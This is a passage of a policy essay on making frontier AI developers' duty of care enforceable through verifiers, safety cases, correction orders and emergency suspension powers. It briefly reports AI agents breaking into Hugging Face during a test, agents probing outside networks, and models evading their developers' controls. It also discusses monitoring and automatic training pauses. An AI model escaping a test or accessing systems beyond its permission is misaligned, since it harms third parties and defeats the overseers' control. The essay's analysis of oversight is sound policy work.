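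Ball also compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster used its network. He thinks foreseeability is an especially poor limit on liability for AI, because people can use intelligence for almost anything. He imagines someone selling water from a spring that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the apes do afterwards.

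The comparison has some force, but AI developers often have a precaution that power companies lack. A developer can train its model to refuse to help build a bomb, whereas a power company can't supply electricity that won't run a bomb factory. Ball also acknowledges that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, so their protection came with strict rules.

His safe harbour is narrower than the immunity in SB 3444 in one respect, because it covers only misuse by customers. He accepts that OpenAI should probably face liability if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded people online. On that reasoning, his safe harbour wouldn't have protected OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

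Private verifiers could give developers better notice than a statute or a court could. A verifier that had inspected a developer's systems could tell the developer which safeguards to add, and could revise that advice a month later. Ball would have verifiers oversee the whole company rather than individual models, since developers update their models constantly. But if a verifier set the standard too low, victims of misuse would lose both the protection it should have given them and their right to sue.

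### What California signed

California adopted outside verification without the legal protection Ball proposed. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, SB 813 on "independent verification organizations" and AB 1405 on AI auditors. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, sponsored SB 813.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary. No developer has to hire a verifier, and a company isn't liable solely because it failed to meet a standard under the law.

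Verification brings almost no legal protection either. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This provision mentions only that an audit took place, not whether the company passed. A developer could cite a good audit in its defence, and a victim could try to use a bad one to show that the developer knew about a weakness.

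An earlier version of the bill would have done more to define sufficient care. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a new state commission would have written a minimum standard for complying with the law and an advanced standard for companies that wanted to exceed it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise to cover every use of AI. It also objected that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards would be advisory or binding, which is a reasonable complaint about notice.

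The final law omits the commission and its two standards. Instead, the agency must consider existing standards, and each applicant proposes the tests and methods it would use. California has therefore made more progress on deciding who is qualified to verify AI systems than on deciding what makes a system safe.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors who check whether companies have the internal controls they need to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer or perform these audits from January 2029. For each deficiency, the auditor's report must, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably fix it. A developer could learn from the report that it lacks a specific safeguard before anyone gets hurt. But the auditor gives the report to the client, so other developers may learn nothing from it. AB 1405 also gives the client no legal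 protection for following the advice.

Congress might go further. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would assess whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. That would address the problem of developers making weak promises under disclosure laws, but verifiers would still need a way to decide what was adequate.

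| Device | How precise is it? | Who writes the details? | How can they change? | Could paperwork be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Precise on deadlines, open on acceptable risk | Independent experts, with outside comments | By revising the code, without amending the Act | Not in principle, because the Commission can examine the safeguards |
| Texas law | Vague about "substantial" compliance with a framework | NIST or another recognised body | Automatically, when the framework changes | Possibly, if courts accept the broader reading |
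| Illinois SB 3444 | Precise about publication, open on safety | The developer | Whenever the developer rewrites its protocol | Largely, unless the developer was reckless or broke its protocol |
| Ball's proposal | As precise as the private body chooses | Competing private bodies | Quickly, without legislation | It depends on how closely the body inspects the developer |
| California's 2026 laws | Precise about auditors' independence, open on safety | The state agency, existing standards bodies and verifiers | Through regular review | No, because an audit is only evidence |

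### Who pays the verifier, and who writes the test

One objection to private verification is that the developer pays for it. Under SB 813, a verifier may charge the developer it assesses, but only at reasonable market rates, and the payment can't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work and bars individuals from auditing a company where they were responsible for the same subject during the previous twelve months. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

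These rules prevent crude bribery but don't remove the incentive to be lenient. Suppose one verifier insists on ten more weeks of tests before a release, and another verifier would accept the tests already done. The developer can hire the second verifier next year, even though neither verifier's fee depended on its findings. Ball recognises the danger of such a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. A government would still need enough expertise to notice when a verifier was too lenient.

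Pooled funding would deal with the incentive more directly. If every developer paid into one fund and a public body assigned the verifiers, a verifier wouldn't lose clients for being strict. Anthropic suggested pooled or government funding in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Supporters of private audits reply that companies already pay the accountants who check their books. At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition argued that registered AI auditors could provide the same kind of public confidence that audited financial statements do, Citizen Portal reports. A Chamber of Commerce witness called the registry "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards. The comparison is weak on this point, because an accountant checks a company's books against existing accounting rules, while an AI auditor may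 have to invent the test as well as apply it.

Industry capture can also happen earlier, when the standards are being written. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Excluding the companies would be a mistake because they know the most about their own systems, but each has a reason to recommend safeguards it already uses and to call expensive ones impractical. A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing its reasons and asking outside experts for evidence, though it needs knowledgeable staff to judge that evidence.

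A safe harbour can also become outdated as the science advances. SB 3444 waived the publication conditions if a developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between its new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer might therefore have relied in 2028 on tests from 2026, even if researchers had since developed much better ones. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the earlier version of SB 813 because experts could update the standards without waiting for a new statute.

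Faster updates make the requirements harder to follow. A developer could finish its tests under the March version of a code and release its model after a stricter version appears in June. The fairest solution is probably to judge the release by the version in force on a fixed date, but to require the developer to respond if it later learns of a serious danger. An expiry date on the safe harbour would also force legislators to check whether its conditions still made sense.

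### When a principle should become a rule

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argued in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that the law should start with broad principles for frontier AI and add more specific rules over time. Their principles are standards, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure. They warned that specific rules can go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes.

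In making their recommendation, they assumed that the risks were poorly understood, that many safety practices were new, and that developers were best placed to improve those practices. They also assumed that developers' incentives differed from the public interest, and that regulators knew too little to write detailed rules but could judge whether a company's practices were adequate. They wrote that the law may need more rules if these assumptions are wrong.

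They recognised that the right level of detail could differ between requirements. This suggests that legislators should ask whether the assumptions still hold for each safety practice, instead of choosing principles or rules for the whole field. After the accidents of July 2026, for example, a regulator could reasonably write a rule requiring basic precautions for cyber tests, such as isolation and monitoring. It still couldn't write a good rule on how many tests are needed to show that a model won't help someone build a biological weapon.

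The general duty would still be needed even where a rule existed. A developer might complete every required isolation check and then notice its agents probing an outside network. A reasonable developer would stop the test, even if the rule did not mention that situation.

Schuett and colleagues also assumed that frontier developers could cope with uncertainty. That is plausible financially, but being able to afford a penalty doesn't make it fair to impose one without warning. Their proposal answers this objection only if a legislature that adopts its principles also adopts the oversight it recommends, in which regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply the principles. A developer can then learn what a regulator expects before it faces a penalty.

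Some developers now want firmer requirements. In March 2024 Anthropic wrote that it wasn't obvious which standards an outside testing system should apply, and that people would have to learn this by trying one. In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside tests of the most powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block a release that failed to meet "high standards of safety". A developer would know from the four areas what it has to test, but not what result would be good enough to release the model.

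## Can the duty be enforced before anyone is harmed?

A regulator can fairly enforce a duty of reasonable care before an accident if it tells the developer what the duty requires in its particular case before punishing it. The regulator asks for evidence of care, names any gap it finds, orders the developer to close the gap by a deadline, and imposes a penalty only if the developer disobeys. British workplace inspectors have had a similar power since the 1970s. As of December 2026, Congress had not given any regulator such a power over frontier AI developers, and the most detailed federal bill dealt better with emergencies than with ordinary carelessness.

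### Asking a developer to prove its care

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would put a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products. Reuters' sources were unnamed Senate aides and a lobbyist, and it could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

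The power to request proof is useful because developers know their own systems best. British law puts the burden of proof on employers partly for a similar reason.

But a request by itself doesn't give the developer much notice. Suppose the secretary asks a developer to prove that its model is safe from theft, the developer sends 200 pages, and six months later the government sues because it found them unconvincing. The developer would have learned no more in advance than Wyndham did. To give real notice, the secretary would have to reply within a fixed time and identify what was missing. Reuters reported no such obligation.

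If a developer asks the regulator about a safeguard and the regulator accepts it, the regulator shouldn't later be able to penalise the developer for relying on that safeguard, unless the facts have changed or the developer misled the regulator. Victims should still be able to sue, because they had no chance to challenge the developer's evidence.

### What a safety case contains

A developer could submit its proof as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

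Suppose a developer claims that a thief with one employee's password could not copy its best model. It would break the claim into parts: the password alone doesn't open the system, no single employee can copy the weights, and any large transfer triggers an alarm that cuts the connection. It would give evidence for each part, such as access records and the results of a simulated theft. It would also state its assumptions and list changes that would invalidate the argument, such as a move to a new data centre. The regulator could then make a precise objection, for example that the simulated thieves had only two days.

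Proving that a system is safe differs from proving that its developer was careful, just as "reasonable assurance" differs from "reasonable care" in SB 1047. A developer might show that the remaining risk is low even though it left out a cheap safeguard that would have reduced the risk further. A safety case offered as proof of care should therefore also list the safeguards the developer rejected, with its estimates of what each would have cost and prevented.

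On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed something similar for its own industry in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing well.) The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

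*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the details of OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documents would cover how OpenAI trains a model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if staff didn't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time.

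The dissent is a good idea, because people who want to continue a training run will tend to find their own argument persuasive. But everyone with a veto would work for OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

By November OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or deployment. It also called training frontier models with no live internet access "the responsible approach". A regulator could use that statement more easily than a general promise to write safety cases, because the regulator can check whether a rival's training systems are connected to the internet. OpenAI went on to propose that all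 developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

### A specific order before a penalty

If the evidence isn't good enough, the regulator needs a way to get the problem fixed. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, an inspector can serve an improvement notice on an employer that is breaking the law, or that has broken it and is likely to do so again. The inspector has to name the legal provision at issue, give reasons and set a deadline at least 21 days away. Ignoring the notice is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

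The employer has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, which can confirm, cancel or change the notice. An appeal suspends the notice until the tribunal decides, so an employer doesn't have to pay for a new safeguard while disputing whether it needs one.

If an activity risks serious injury, the inspector can serve a prohibition notice instead. This can stop the activity at once, and it stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court decided a case about corroded stairways on a Chevron oil platform. Chevron had tested the metal after receiving the notice and found it strong enough. The court ruled that a tribunal can consider evidence that became available after the inspector served the notice. AI regulators would need a similar rule, since a developer may only be able to run the decisive test after it receives the order.

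An American legislature would have to change two features of the British system. British inspectors don't have to tell the employer how to fix the problem, so a notice can leave the employer unsure what would be enough. Prosecutors can also still charge the employer with the original breach, so a legislature that wants to punish only disobeying a notice has to write that into the statute.

### One case from request to penalty

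Suppose a statute requires developers to take reasonable care against theft of their models, and lets a regulator issue correction orders.

1. **Request.** On 1 March the regulator asks a developer to prove that it takes reasonable care to protect its best model. The developer submits a safety case showing that it encrypts the weights and that forty employees can copy them.
2. **Reply.** On 1 April the regulator answers that the evidence is inadequate on one point. Any of the forty could copy the weights alone, and nobody would notice until the monthly check of the logs. It gives the developer three weeks to comment.
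3. **Order.** On 1 May the regulator orders the developer to ensure by 30 June that nobody can copy the weights without a second employee's approval. The developer can use another method if the regulator agrees in writing that it works equally well.
4. **Appeal.** The developer appeals on 15 May, which suspends the order. It argues that engineers on night shifts must be able to restore a crashed server alone. On 15 July the tribunal upholds the order but exempts copies that stay inside the same data centre, and moves the deadline to 14 August.
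5. **Penalty.** On 1 September an inspector finds that nine engineers can still copy the weights to an outside computer alone. The regulator imposes a penalty of $200,000 for each of the 18 days since the deadline, or $3.6 million.

The developer knew from the statute that it had to protect the weights. It first learned of the specific gap on 1 April, received its first binding instruction on 1 May, and knew the final wording on 15 July. It pays nothing for the months before the deadline, although its security was just as weak then.

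The order avoids the defect in the FTC's order against LabMD because it names the missing measure. At the penalty stage, the regulator only has to prove that one person could still copy the weights to an outside computer. During the appeal, when the developer couldn't yet be fined, the experts argued about whether a second approval was reasonable. The order will eventually go out of date, so the regulator should have to review it after perhaps two years.

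The regulator should also publish the order, leaving out details that would help a thief. Other developers could then see what the regulator considers inadequate and object if it demanded less of a favoured company.

The main weakness of this procedure is that it took more than five months. Somebody could have stolen the model in April.

### Powers to stop a model

Two federal proposals would let the government act faster in an emergency. One is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with his co-author, Representative Lori Trahan. The other is a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated among lawmakers. Business Today described the draft, drawing on a Politico report.

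| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the danger | Help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, or a model that evades its developer's controls |
| How soon | "Present or impending" | "Imminent" |
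| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When a court is involved | After a final order | Before any suspension |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent to wait, the secretary could issue the order first but would have to explain why in writing.

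The order would have to describe the dangerous practice "with reasonable particularity" and identify any correction that would remove the danger. It would also have to set out the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, at which the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

A provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which a court could hear only constitutional claims. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after making new findings. Developers could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

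Anthropic's draft gives developers more protection, because a judge would have to agree before the government could stop anything. Anthropic had experienced the alternative in June, when Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, AFP reports.

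The FRONTIER Act's approach seems better for a real emergency, because a developer can recover from wrongly losing 45 days but 50 deaths are irreversible. But the ban on early court review is hard to justify for an order that might cost billions of dollars. A judge could review a provisional order within a week while it stayed in force.

Neither emergency power would help much in the example of the forty employees. Giving them access to the weights was careless, but the regulator would struggle to show that a catastrophe was impending.

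The FRONTIER Act has a procedure for such cases, but its enforcement is too limited. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would recommend corrections after each assessment. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about them, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. The bill requires these replies and punishes false ones, but it sets no penalty for failing to make a recommended correction unless that failure breaks the developer's own safety framework or another requirement.

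The verifier would also apply a weaker test than reasonable care. Under the bill, a developer has reduced the risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. A $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, preventing $500 million of expected harm. The model would pass the bill's test without the safeguard, but omitting it would be negligent under Hand's test.

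### The federal proposals in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. In early September, sources told Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) that only the Senate bill had a chance before 2027. A day later, Gold (2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Nobody had published a text by 14 September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and none appears to have been published since. President Trump also suggested that month that he wouldn't sign new AI rules.

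Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was by then rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

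The rewrite would reportedly expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. It would override only less strict state laws. The original would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. It was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Both the original and Anthropic's draft would therefore replace much of what states have done. The original would not override generally applicable state laws, which should include ordinary negligence law.

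Senator Maria Cantwell published principles in October instead of a bill. Under them, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. She left the method of enforcement open. Crowell & Moring describe two proposals that go further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a safety agency, and a plan by Representative Ted Lieu would let the homeland security secretary order shutdowns after certain catastrophic incidents.

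Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override the veto.

### Does the first violation go unpunished?

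A developer that faces a penalty only after ignoring an order has little reason to act before the order arrives. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a month and the regulator has a 5% chance each month of noticing that it is missing. The developer can expect to operate without the safeguard for about 20 months, save $20 million, and then comply without paying a fine.

A legislature could allow immediate penalties for reckless or plainly dangerous conduct. A developer that leaves its best model on a public server, or ignores a serious danger its own engineers reported, doesn't need a letter from the regulator to know that it has been careless. But a regulator could stretch "plainly dangerous" to cover any decision it disliked after an accident. To prevent this, the legislature could limit these penalties to developers that break a published rule, submit false evidence or disregard a serious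 risk they know about.

For less obvious failures, the regulator could make the developer repay what it saved. In the example, it would pay $20 million and gain nothing from the delay. This is fairer than a fine because it only takes away what the developer gained, though the developer could still complain that nobody had told it to spend the money. Victims could also sue for any harm during those 20 months if it is the kind that courts compensate.

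### Expertise, licensing and urgent dangers

A regulator that doesn't understand a safety case may approve a bad one or demand the wrong correction. The procedure makes the regulator's job somewhat easier, because finding a flaw in a developer's argument is simpler than designing a whole safety programme. The Commerce Department already employs AI safety researchers. An aide to Cantwell's committee suggested to Roll Call that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Private verifiers could fill other gaps.

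Review could also turn into licensing. If a developer has to wait for an answer before every training run, the regulator can block a run by doing nothing. A legislature could avoid this by letting the developer continue after it submits its evidence, unless the regulator objects within, say, 30 days. The FRONTIER Act's registration requirement also stops short of licensing. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before building or releasing a frontier model, but it wouldn't need anyone to approve its safeguards.

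Licensing may still be justified for a few irreversible decisions. For example, no correction order can recover a model's weights once a developer has released them to the public. If a legislature wants to require approval before such a release, it should openly create a licence with published criteria, a deadline and an appeal. Otherwise a regulator may create one informally by never accepting the evidence as sufficient.

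An emergency order can work without advance warning because it controls only future conduct. But even an order issued within an hour is too slow for agents that can attack another company's computers in minutes, and a regulator can't order a stop to an attack nobody has noticed. The best protection is to require safeguards in advance. A regulator could require a developer to cut its training systems off from the internet and to pause a run automatically when a serious alert goes unanswered, as OpenAI's guidelines propose. It could then penalise a developer that had switched off the automatic pause, even if no agent had escaped.
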